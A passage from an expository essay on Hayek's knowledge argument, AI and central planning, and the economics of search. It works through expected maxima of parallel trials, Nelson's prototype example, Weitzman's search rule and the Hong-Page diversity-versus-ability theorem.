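In the first ten economies the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 and 0.27 for the two markets. The planner also won in five further economies, and in another hundred that Fernández Salguero added as a check. But the program assigns firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy about 41 per cent of the sectors have no firm, and new firms cannot enter. The planner can use local information that is unavailable to everyone else, and it follows a rule that favours essential goods, which the scoring also rewards. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

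Fernández Salguero concedes all this and says the results do not show that planning is better in practice. The simulation also leaves out discovery, since nobody in it can invent a product or a method, and innovation appears only as a penalty that grows with outside disruption. It doesn't test polycentric planning either, in which many centres plan without orders from a common superior, because its regions make no decisions of their own. The simulation does support Lange on computing speed. The program solved a system of 2,600 sectors in about a hundredth of a second, and Fernández Salguero concludes that computation is not what limits planning.

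Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, address the central premise of Hayek's 1945 argument by asking what happens if local knowledge can be passed to the centre. They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as those in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong incentive to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. As long as the knowledge stays in her head, she should own the café. AI may change this by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and by letting headquarters process far more of it.

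In the model with two managers, central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins once joint direction makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters has the capacity to handle only K, the condition becomes

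λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 2.49 if headquarters can handle five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. More processing power can therefore favour central control even when the benefits of coordination stay the same.

As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell its shops when to mix dough and which varieties to bake, and how Walmart's head office took over stocking decisions from its stores. These cases show that a firm can centralise decisions its branches used to make, but not that one authority could replace all the firms, because both chains still had to compete with other retailers. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about Hayek and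 command economies. He adds that knowledge can also move from the centre outwards. AI could give the owner of a single restaurant the forecasting and stock-control skills that only a head office used to have, and then she might not need the chain.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of innovation and uncertainty, when Hayek's 1968 argument matters most. AI weakens his 1945 argument as far as it can collect and use what people know. To answer the 1968 argument, it would have to predict the results of trials nobody has run, or run them itself. DBx (2026), writing on an economics blog, quotes a July 2026 newspaper report in which the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek and warned that collecting knowledge for one centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge" as central planning. DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an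 abacus can. This comparison is weak because AI may be able to learn a shopkeeper's trade from her sales records, which an abacus cannot do.

### Can anyone check that competition works?

Hayek claimed in 1968 that nobody can test how well competition works in the cases where it is of interest. To judge how many of the relevant facts competitors had found, an observer would have to know all those facts already, and then there would be no need for the competition. Hayek thought the same was true of scientific method, which people trust because it has given better results than the alternatives.

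By Hayek's reasoning, we can't measure what share of all possible discoveries competition makes, but we can still compare societies that use it with societies that don't. If one town has free bakers and another has a ministry recipe, people can taste both loaves and say which is better without knowing the best loaf possible. Hayek accepted this kind of test, and said that the history of civilisation "emphatically" favours societies that use competition. His claim therefore depends on historical evidence, in which the effect of competition is hard to isolate. Competitive societies may also differ from others in their laws, wealth and education, just as Mill's Europe differed from China in more than variety. Hayek himself pointed out that fast growth may only show that a country is catching up after bad policies, so growth rates alone can't show whether competition works better.

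He was also too quick to dismiss tests in which the observer knows the answer. Doctors test a new diagnostic method on patients whose illness they have already identified by other means, to learn how far to trust it with other patients. A researcher could likewise hide a solution from the participants and see whether rival teams or a single committee find it more often. The result might not carry over to real markets, but it would still be evidence. In the same lecture, Hayek made a testable prediction that studies would find faster growth where wages are more flexible, though he knew of no such studies.

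### Discovery and the people who lose by it

Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, argues that Hayek left out the most important thing competition discovers, which is new products and technologies. These come from competition through innovation, while competition over prices and costs reveals which plans work under present conditions. Witt is right about this gap, since Hayek said in the lecture that he would not discuss competition's role in technical progress, although he did discuss people who experiment with new procedures. The omission matters because new technology can ruin people who had no part in it and do damage nobody foresaw.

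Suppose 100 people each earn £100 a week. An invention raises the incomes of 90 of them by £10 and cuts those of the other ten, whose trade it replaces, by £60. The average rises by £3, but ten people have lost most of their income. Hayek's standard is whether a person picked at random has better prospects, and that person's average income does rise. But the same person has a one in ten chance of losing £60, and many people would refuse that bet. Witt notes that nobody sells insurance against inventions that don't exist yet. He suggests this is one reason voters support unemployment benefits and similar payments, which Hayek tended to dismiss as privileges for groups that wanted to keep their position.

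In this example the 90 winners could pay about £6.67 each, make up the whole loss of the other ten, and still be better off. This works only if the payments don't discourage invention or keep people in jobs that nobody needs, and Hayek especially feared the second. But he did not oppose all such protection. Witt notes that he supported a minimum income for people who could not earn a living in the market. In the 1968 lecture Hayek also proposed that employers guarantee their workers' total real wages for a year, while the pay of particular groups rose or fell.

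Compensation is harder when the harm is unknown. Witt's example is chlorofluorocarbon gas, which manufacturers introduced as a cheap refrigerant and aerosol propellant. It had been in wide use for years before people learned that it was destroying the ozone layer. No government could have taxed or banned it in time, because nobody had predicted the effect. Witt sees a dilemma for liberals, since letting inventors go ahead freely may harm people who never agreed to the risk, but giving those people an absolute right to protection from unknown harm would allow hardly any major invention.

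So even if competition discovers more than planning does, it may not benefit everyone. Planning has the same problem, because a ministry choosing the gas for every refrigerator in the country would have known no more about the ozone layer than the manufacturers did. Witt lets voters decide how much risk a society should accept for the sake of innovation. Voters can't foresee the harms any better, but they will have to live with them.

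## How much does one more trial add?

Hayek admitted that discovery is costly, so people who accept his argument still have to decide how many trials are worth running. When only the best result counts, the answer depends on how much each extra trial raises the expected maximum, which is the average quality of the best of n trials.

### The best of many loaves

Suppose a panel scores bread, and the scores of the loaves bakers might make follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of loaves score between 40 and 60. One baker's loaf will score 50 on average. With two independent bakers, the better loaf's score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The gap averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations, so the better loaf averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or 55.6 points.

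With more bakers, calculating the expected maximum requires an integral. Let F(x) be the chance that one loaf scores below x, and f(x) the height of the bell curve at x. Any of the n loaves may be the best, and if the best scores x, the other n − 1 must all score less. The expected maximum is therefore the integral of x · n · F(x)^(n−1) · f(x) over all possible scores. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page comparing ways to compute this, lists 1.54 standard deviations for ten trials and 2.51 for a hundred. For a thousand, a formula in the journal article *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24. So the best loaf in town averages 65.4 points with ten bakers, 75.1 with a hundred and 82.4 with a thousand.

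The second baker raises the expected best by 5.6 points, the eleventh by about 0.5 and the 101st by less than 0.04. Most of this decline comes from the falling chance of setting a record. All eleven loaves are equally likely to be the best, so the eleventh baker beats the previous ten one time in 11, and the 101st beats the previous hundred one time in 101. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) shows that the chance falls this way whatever distribution the trials come from. The margin of each new record also tends to shrink, because better loaves become rare faster and faster towards the upper end of a bell curve. A record by the eleventh baker beats the old one by about 5.2 points on average, and a record by the 101st by about 3.6.

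### When a few successes are enormous

The chance of a record is the same for every distribution, so the value of more trials depends on how far a new record beats the old one. On a bell curve the margin is modest. It can be very large under a Pareto distribution, which describes quantities such as city sizes, where most cases are small and a few are huge. With exponent a, the chance that a result exceeds x times the smallest possible value is x^(−a). If a is 2, one result in a hundred is more than ten times that minimum, one in 10,000 is more than a hundred times it, and a new record is on average double the old one, however high the old one was.

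Jones's reasoning shows how fast the best result grows with more trials. After n trials, the chance that the next one beats the current best, Z, is about 1/n. Under a Pareto distribution that chance is also Z^(−a), so Z is roughly n^(1/a). A smaller a means a heavier tail and faster growth. Newman derives the same growth rate in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* and puts a between 1 and 2 for most such distributions in nature. In that range, ten times as many trials make the best result about three to ten times as large.

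| Independent trials | Normal: best result, in standard deviations above the average | Pareto with a = 2: best result, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 28.0 |

Returns diminish in the Pareto case too, but so slowly that many more trials can be worth their cost. Suppose the average result is worth £2,000 and each trial costs £20. If values are normal with a standard deviation of £1,000, the 22nd trial adds £20.50 and the 23rd adds £19.50, so the search should stop at 22. If values are Pareto with a = 2, it should stop at about 1,960. Doubling the price of a trial to £40 cuts these numbers to 12 and about 490. So two sponsors in different fields, with the same average result and the same cost per trial, could be right to fund numbers of trials that differ by a factor of 40 or more.

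It is hard to know which kind of tail the payoffs in a field have. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of all profits in the samples he and a colleague studied. But the payoffs mostly fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve. Its tail is much heavier than a bell curve's but eventually thinner than any Pareto tail. Newman points out that data are noisiest at the far end of the tail, where there are few cases, and that is the part a sponsor most needs to know about.

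Jones argues that progress may not require heavy tails, because new ideas often combine old ones and the number of combinations grows very fast. Ten ingredients that a baker may use or leave out allow 1,024 recipes, and twenty allow more than a million. Most of these will be bad. But if quality has an exponential tail, which is thinner than a Pareto tail, the best recipe improves with the logarithm of the number tried. The logarithm of a million is about twice that of a thousand, so doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, provided somebody can evaluate all the recipes. Jones sees the rising numbers of patents and academic publications as support for this account, because with a Pareto tail, steady growth would have required only a constant flow of valuable ideas.

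Companies that run A/B tests, in which random groups of customers see different versions of a product, must choose between many rough trials and a few careful ones. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the economists who first posed this choice as a mathematical problem. They found that a few large tests are best unless the tail is very heavy, in which case a firm should try more ideas with fewer customers each. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) also advises firms to test many more ideas on smaller groups, and accept weaker statistical evidence, where extra tests cost nothing. Firms pick the wrong winner more often with small tests, but a huge success tends to show up even in a small one.

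### Why investors spread their money and searchers spread their trials

The advice to make many trials sounds like the advice to spread savings over many shares, but the two work differently. An investor who puts equal sums into n shares receives the average of their returns. Suppose each return has variance s², the square of its standard deviation, and each pair of returns has correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. To find the variance of the average, add the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) terms of size rs² that come from the pairs, and divide by n². The result is

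s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Spreading money across shares makes the return safer without raising its average. If each share's return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an equal mix of ten uncorrelated shares has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the correlation between each pair is 0.75, the figure for ten shares is 17.6 points, and adding more shares can't bring it below 17.3.

A searcher keeps the best result and discards the rest, so a wider spread of results helps. Under a normal distribution, the gain over the average is s times the figure in the table, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the gain. In an invented example, cautious bakers make loaves that average 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, and bold bakers make loaves that average 45 with a standard deviation of 10. A town with one baker should want a cautious one. With four bakers, the best bold loaf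 is slightly better on average than the best cautious loaf, and with ten it averages 60.4 points, compared with 57.7. An investor with equal shares in all the bakeries would still prefer the cautious bakers, who have the higher average and the lower risk.

Correlation hurts them both. To find its effect on a searcher, we can split each loaf's departure from the average into a shared part, such as the quality of the year's flour, and a private part, such as the baker's own idea. If every pair of loaves has correlation r, the shared part has standard deviation s√r and each private part s√(1 − r). *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses this split in a mathematical proof. The shared part is zero on average and changes every loaf by the same amount, so choosing the best loaf gains nothing from it. The gain comes only from the private parts, so correlation multiplies the expected gain by √(1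 − r).

With a correlation of 0.75, this factor is one half. The expected maximum of a hundred correlated trials is then 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for ten independent trials. Matching those ten would require nearly 600 correlated trials. A sponsor whose researchers all trained in the same few laboratories may therefore gain more by paying for one unfamiliar approach than by adding dozens of familiar ones.

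Trials that tend to succeed when the others fail can do better than independent ones, but the advantage shrinks as the number of trials grows. With two bakers, if one loaf is always exactly as far above the average as the other is below it, the better one averages 58.0 points, against 55.6 for independent loaves. But three loaves cannot all be opposites of one another, and the more trials there are, the less each can differ from all the rest. Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima*, proved that for n trials with normal results, no pattern of correlation can increase the expected gain over the average by more than a factor of √(n/(n − 1)). That factor is 1.41 for two trials, 1.05 for ten and 1.005 for a hundred, so independence is nearly the best possible for all but very small searches.

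Investors are more like searchers when returns have heavy tails. A venture capital fund receives the total return from its shares in all its start-ups, but one company may supply much of that total. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) models the returns with a power law and uses the same n^(1/a) growth for the best investment. If a is 2, the best of a hundred start-ups contributes about 9 per cent of the fund's expected total, and if a is 1.1, about 63 per cent. The variance formula fails for these funds because a Pareto distribution has no finite variance when a is 2 or less. Such a fund spreads its money partly for safety and partly to avoid missing a company that could supply much of its return.

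### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson published an example in which time matters as well as money. An air force needs one new fighter and has several competing designs. Building and flying a prototype of any design costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is Type I or Type II. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being Type I. A Type I design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a Type II design needs another $100 million and 50 months. If any prototype turns out to be Type I, the air force finishes one design of that type. Otherwise it has to finish a Type II.

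With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90, and the expected time in months is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58. With two prototypes at once, the chance that both are Type II is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88 and the expected time is 20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an expected $12 million, because it cuts the chance of having to finish the more expensive Type II design from 0.6 to 0.36. The apparent duplication therefore lowers the expected total cost by $2 million and the expected time by 7.2 months.

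| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost if each month adds $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

From the third prototype on, each added prototype saves time but raises the expected cost. The third adds $2.8 million and saves 4.3 months, or about $650,000 for each month saved. The fourth costs about $2.2 million for each month it saves. If a month's delay costs the air force $1 million, as Nelson supposed, three prototypes are best.

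Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype, not with prototypes built one after another. Suppose the air force builds up to three prototypes, one at a time, and stops as soon as one is not Type II. If all three are Type II, it develops the third anyway. It always pays for the first prototype, pays for a second with chance 0.6, and pays for a third with chance 0.36, so the prototypes cost 10 × 1.96 = $19.6 million on average. Finishing the chosen design adds an average of 0.784 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = $60.8 million. The total of $80.4 million is less than for any of Nelson's parallel plans, but the fighter takes 65.7 months.

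Scherer's correction shows that two parallel prototypes are not the cheapest choice, but it does not refute Nelson's argument for haste. If each month costs $1 million, the series plan costs a total of $146.1 million, while building three prototypes at once costs $137.3 million.

The air force could also combine the methods by building two prototypes at a time and starting again with two new designs whenever both are Type II. This takes 1/0.64, or about 1.56, rounds on average. The expected cost is $81.3 million and the expected time is 51.3 months, for a total of $132.5 million including the cost of delay. That is lower than the total for any plan so far, provided there are enough new designs with the same 0.4 chance of being Type I.

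### When to make trials at once

The main reason to run trials in parallel is to avoid delay. In Scherer's account, delay means losing the benefits the finished project would have brought in the meantime, so the more valuable the result, the more trials an organisation should run at once. In wartime, an early answer may be worth almost any duplication, as American officials judged when they backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb.

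Parallel trials also have to reveal something early and cheaply. Nelson (1959) recommended them when the technical advance is large, when it is very uncertain which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. His study, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, was written for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. In the fighter example, if each prototype cost $20 million, the expected total cost would be $100 million with one prototype and $108 million with two. The second would still save 7.2 months, but the air force would pay more than $1 million for each month saved.

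Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) draws on about fifty RAND case studies that show how uncertain development projects were. Of six fighters, four ended up with engines other than the planned ones, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and three came to serve quite different purposes. Only one had both the technology and the kind of role that its planners had intended. But Klein adds that uncertainty alone isn't a reason to develop several designs. If the only way to learn what a design will cost is to spend the full $100 million on it, the developer may as well choose the one with the better estimate. Early tests make it worth developing several designs at once. Klein's cases also suggest that Nelson's example is too simple, since many of the later problems may not show up in a real prototype.

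Series search works better when each failure teaches the next team something, or when one success is enough. Parallel search becomes more attractive when teams can learn from one another while they work, or when several successes are useful because customers have different tastes. In Scherer's analysis, the more promising approaches should be tried first.

His calculations suggest that spreading trials over a short period can raise profits substantially, but that spreading them out further adds little. In one case each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of success, as in early screening for new drugs, and a success earns $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, with a 0.66 chance of at least one success. If half can wait until the second year and run only if the first half fails, the most profitable planned number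 is 174, with a 0.83 chance. Profits are substantially higher, even though the expected search time rises from 1 year to 1.42. Spreading the trials over four years raises the planned number to 264 and the chance of success to 0.93, but profits are barely higher than under the two-year plan.

Batches that grow over time are slightly cheaper than equal ones. In another example, each trial has a 1 in 20 chance and the sponsor wants a 95 per cent chance of success within six periods. The best plan has 6 trials in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. Small early batches make sense because an early success cancels all the later ones. The sponsor pays for the last 17 trials only if all 43 earlier ones fail.

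### Scherer's dartboard

These calculations assume that all successes are equally valuable and that the search can end after the first. Scherer also simulated the opposite case, in which payoffs differ enormously and every different success earns money. He treated research projects as darts thrown at a board of 100 cells. Each cell holds a payoff drawn from a log-normal distribution, with a typical value of $1,000 and a few values in the hundreds of thousands. Every dart is equally likely to hit any cell. A second dart in the same cell earns nothing, because a second, nearly identical product would only divide an existing market. Scherer generated 40 boards, threw between 5 and 100 darts at each, and varied the cost of a throw from nothing to $12,000.

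For comparison, he calculated how many darts a thrower with perfect aim would need to hit every cell worth more than a throw costs.

| Cost per throw | Throws with perfect aim | Most profitable number of random throws |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 29 | 100 or more |
| $6,000 | 22 | 50 |
| $8,000 | 19 | 20 |

When throws are cheap, an uninformed thrower should make many more of them than an informed one, because most darts land on poor cells and the few that hit rich cells cover the cost of all the throws. When throws are expensive, the best number is nearly the same for both. But the exact figures depend heavily on luck. The value of the richest cell on a board ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124. At $6,000 a throw, profits peaked at 20 throws, fell, and peaked again at 50, and an earlier run with the same settings had a peak at 25. Scherer is confident only that when the average throw barely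 covers its cost, the best number is between 15 and 40.

In the runs with 100 throws, about 36 darts hit a cell that another dart had already hit. This is roughly what we would expect by chance, since the probability that all 100 darts miss any given cell is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. After 50 independent throws, the next has only about a 0.6 chance of hitting a new cell. So even independent trials waste many throws when nobody knows where the others have aimed. Correlated throws would cluster in one part of the board and waste more.

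In the dartboard example, Scherer adds up all the different payoffs a searcher hits, whereas the bakery example counts only the best loaf. His results therefore suit a market where people buy many kinds of product, but they overstate the value of extra trials for a problem that needs a single answer.

### Which trial to make first

When trials run one after another, somebody has to decide their order and when to stop. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher who faces a set of closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost, delay and odds for the reward inside, and the searcher may keep only the best reward she finds.

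Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box while keeping the sure reward as a fallback. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. A box's reservation price doesn't depend on the other boxes. In the simplest case, with no delay, a box costs c to open and contains a reward R with chance p and otherwise nothing. Its reservation price is R − c/p. If the reward is £1,000, a recipe that costs £50 to test and has a 0.5 chance of success has a reservation price of £900. One that costs £10 and has only a 0.2 chance has a reservation price of £950, so she should test it first.

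The rule often puts risky options ahead of safe ones. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two processes and will use the better one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal chance. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 0.2 chance of saving 240 and a 0.8 chance of saving nothing. Interest is 10 per cent per period. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet starting with omega gives an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The reservation prices, about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha, give the same order. Success with omega ends the search, and after a failure the firm can still develop alpha, so the chance of failure counts for little in deciding the order. The difference in value is small, but omega comes first even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer and has the higher average saving.

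Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher opens one box at a time, knows the odds for each, and learns nothing about one box by opening another. It doesn't cover parallel search, and it fails when trials are correlated, because a failed rye loaf may lower the odds for every other rye. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices still give the best order for many searchers who learn about the odds as they go.

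A ministry with a test kitchen could follow such a rule, but ten separate bakers could not, because none of them decides what the others try or when they give up. The ministry would still probably have to ask the bakers what each recipe costs to test and how likely it is to succeed.

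## Can different methods make up for lesser skill?

The calculations so far treat each trial as separate and mostly count only the best result. People can also work on one solution in turn, each starting where the last person got stuck. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled this and argued that a team with varied methods can beat a team of the best individuals. In their example, an organisation tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants at random. They argue that under certain conditions it should hire at random.

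### A relay around a ring

The search landscape in their computer model is a ring of 2,000 places, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher has an ordered list of three different step sizes, each between 1 and 12. If her list is (1, 4, 11), she first looks one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. She then does the same with four places ahead of her current position, then eleven, then one again. She stops when none of her three steps leads to a higher value. That place is a local peak for her, though someone with other step sizes might find a higher value from there.

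The order of the steps matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible searchers. Hong and Page measured each searcher's ability by the average value of the places where she stopped, across all 2,000 starting places. They then formed one team from the ten searchers with the highest scores and another from ten drawn at random. In each team, the first member searched until she was stuck, the next continued from there, and they kept taking turns until nobody could improve the solution.

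In a typical run, members of the top team averaged 87.1 points on their own and members of the random team 85.6. As teams, however, the top team scored 93.2 and the random team 94.7. The random team also won on average over 50 runs, in each version of the experiment:

| Team size | Longest step allowed | Top team | Random team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
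| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The top team does worse because its members are so alike. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment and listed the nine best searchers on several rings. On one ring, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and they had only five different step sizes in total. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, point out that a random team of ten has all twelve step sizes nearly half the time. It lacks two or more only about 13 per cent of the time.

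A team can stop only where every member is stuck. If it has m different step sizes, its stopping place must be better than m other places. The best of m + 1 random values averages 100 × (m + 1)/(m + 2), which is 80 for three step sizes, 86 for five and 93 for all twelve. The simulated teams score somewhat higher because climbing leads to high peaks more often than low ones, but extra step sizes still help them by adding places that the stopping place must beat.

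The differences in skill were small. In the typical run, the worst of the 1,320 searchers scored 84.3 and the best 87.3, so the model doesn't compare experts with beginners. A single searcher with all twelve step sizes would also do about as well as the random team, so the team has an advantage only because the model limits each searcher to three.

### Two experts and a weaker partner

A ring of eight places is small enough to follow by hand.

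| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 10 |

Two experts both use steps of 1 and 2, but one tries the short step first and the other tries the long one first. Starting at place 2, both stop at place 4, which is worth 80, because the places they can reach from there, 5 and 6, are worth less. Each expert averages 87.5 over all eight starting places, and the pair does no better because both get stuck at the same places.

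A third searcher uses steps of 3 and 4. He averages only 78.8, and from place 2 he gets no further than place 6, worth 50. But if an expert gives him place 4 as a starting point, he looks three places ahead and finds place 7, the best on the ring. Together, he and either expert reach 100 from every starting place.

If the expert and the weaker searcher had both started at place 2, worked separately and kept the better result, they would have reached 80. They reached 100 only by building on the expert's result. But relays are not always better than separate work. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020, *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*) found in simulations and experiments that the better method depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

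### What the theorem requires

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, now known as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes a population of searchers who agree about the value of every solution and meet these conditions:

1. No searcher ever makes a solution worse.
2. No searcher finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best, somebody in the population can improve it.
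4. One searcher has a higher average score than all the others.

Then, with probability 1, there is some team size at which a randomly drawn team beats an equally large team of the best performers from a bigger random draw.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with dice. Suppose there are six kinds of searcher, one for each face of a die, and any number of copies of each. A random team picked by fifty rolls has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of including all six kinds, and then somebody can always improve the solution until the team reaches the best one. The top team is the fifty best performers from a pool picked by another 10,000 rolls. About 1,667 of that pool are copies of the single best searcher, so the top team is fifty copies of her. They all get stuck where she does, so the team sometimes fails. The theorem therefore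 compares a team that includes every kind of searcher with a team of only one kind.

The Hong-Page theorem depends mostly on the condition that somebody can always improve the solution. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows why with an example of four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The first solver can turn a into b and c into d. The second can only turn b into c, and the third can only turn a into b. Working alone, they average 0.75, 0.69 and 0.69 across the four starting points.

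The first and second solvers together always reach d, because the second gets past b, where the first is stuck. The first and third together average 0.75, the same as the first alone. The second and third solvers are equally able on their own and both differ from the first, but the third adds nothing to the team. Romaniega concludes that the theorem needs people who succeed where others fail, and that difference alone is not enough. Hong and Page similarly wrote that a person's value to a team depends on the methods the others already have.

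### Is the theorem trivial, and is it misused?

Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated, trivial once corrected, and irrelevant to hiring. The error arises when two solutions are equally good. One team member can then swap the first for the second and another can swap it back, so the team keeps switching without improving. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes this. Grim and colleagues report that Page had already made a sufficient assumption in his 2007 book *The Difference*, and that his 2015 reply showed that this part of the criticism is easy to get around.

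The charge of triviality is largely right, since the conclusion follows quickly from the fact that the random team contains everybody. Triviality alone is no fault in a theorem, but using this one as evidence about real teams is a problem. In *The Difference*, Page advised employers choosing two hundred people from thousands of capable applicants to seek out difference instead of simply ranking them by score. Thompson replies that the theorem doesn't cover this case, because it needs an unlimited supply of identical copies of each applicant. The theorem also assumes that several copies of one searcher achieve no more than one. Ten copies of a house-painting program might paint the same wall ten times, she says, but ten human painters would divide up the walls.

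Romaniega examines each assumption and proves simpler versions of the theorem without the random draws. He points out that under these assumptions the random team always ends in unanimous agreement on the right answer, which is not how politics works. He mainly criticizes the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the theorem to argue that including more people helps democracies make better decisions. He also proves a rival theorem, without the copies, in which ability beats diversity. But that theorem also depends on its assumptions, and proving it does not show which set of assumptions fits a parliament or a company.

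The theorem doesn't explain the computer experiment either, so the simulation has to be judged as evidence on its own. The theorem assumes that some searcher can always improve on a solution that isn't the best. When steps can be up to 20 places long, a searcher can move from the second-highest value on the ring to the highest only if the highest is within the next 20 places, which has a chance of about 1 in 100. Otherwise all 6,840 possible searchers are stuck at the second-highest value, and the assumption fails.

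Thompson reproduced the simulation's results but explained them differently. She credits the random team's success to randomness, since computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search program. To test this, she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

The defenders answer that the measure was at fault, because it counts the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different though they contain the same step sizes. When Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many step sizes as possible, with no random choice, those teams did significantly better than random ones. Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, also defended diversity as the explanation in a separate 2019 paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. This reply is convincing. Nobody in the ring of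 eight places was chosen at random, and the weaker searcher still helped because he had steps the experts lacked.

According to Grim and colleagues, Daniel Kuehn's 2017 reply to Thompson showed that her other objections do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. That may be true of theorists who claim only that diversity can beat ability, but Grim and colleagues also found people citing the model as proof that it generally does. One author relied on the model to argue that doctors should move away from evidence-based medicine towards a mixture of approaches, and a brief to the US Supreme Court cited it in favour of diversity in the armed forces. Hong and Page modelled only differences in method. They thought background and experience might influence people's methods, but warned that groups of people with different backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust.

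### When skill carries over to new problems

On Hong and Page's ring, the values of neighbouring places are unrelated, so a searcher who does well on one ring has no particular advantage on the next. In the runs that Grim and colleagues report, steps of 4 and 12 appear in all the best lists on the first ring and in none of the best lists on the second or third. The top searchers were more lucky than skilled, because skill should carry over to similar problems. Someone who is expert at judging the fuel economy of this year's cars, for example, should also be good at judging next year's.

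Grim and colleagues therefore made the ring smoother by setting random values only at some places and joining them with straight slopes. When every place had a random value, random teams of nine had beaten top teams by 94.82 to 92.53. The top teams won once the random values were more than about four places apart on average. At an average distance of six places, they led by a small but consistent margin, 76.0 to 75.6.

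Skill also began to carry over from one ring to another. At a distance of ten, almost all the best searchers had a step of 1, which can climb any slope to its top, and a step of 12, which is most likely to jump a valley. These steps work on most rings of that kind, so the searchers who have them can fairly be called experts.

Random teams can also beat experts on smooth landscapes. When the random values were an average of eight places apart, the top team won if steps were limited to 12 places, but the random team won if the limit was 24. As a rough rule, random teams did better when the longest step was at least three times the average distance between the random values. They also gained when all members searched from the same place at once and the team then moved to the best place anyone had found. Small teams did better with top performers, and in many respects mixed teams did better than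 either kind.

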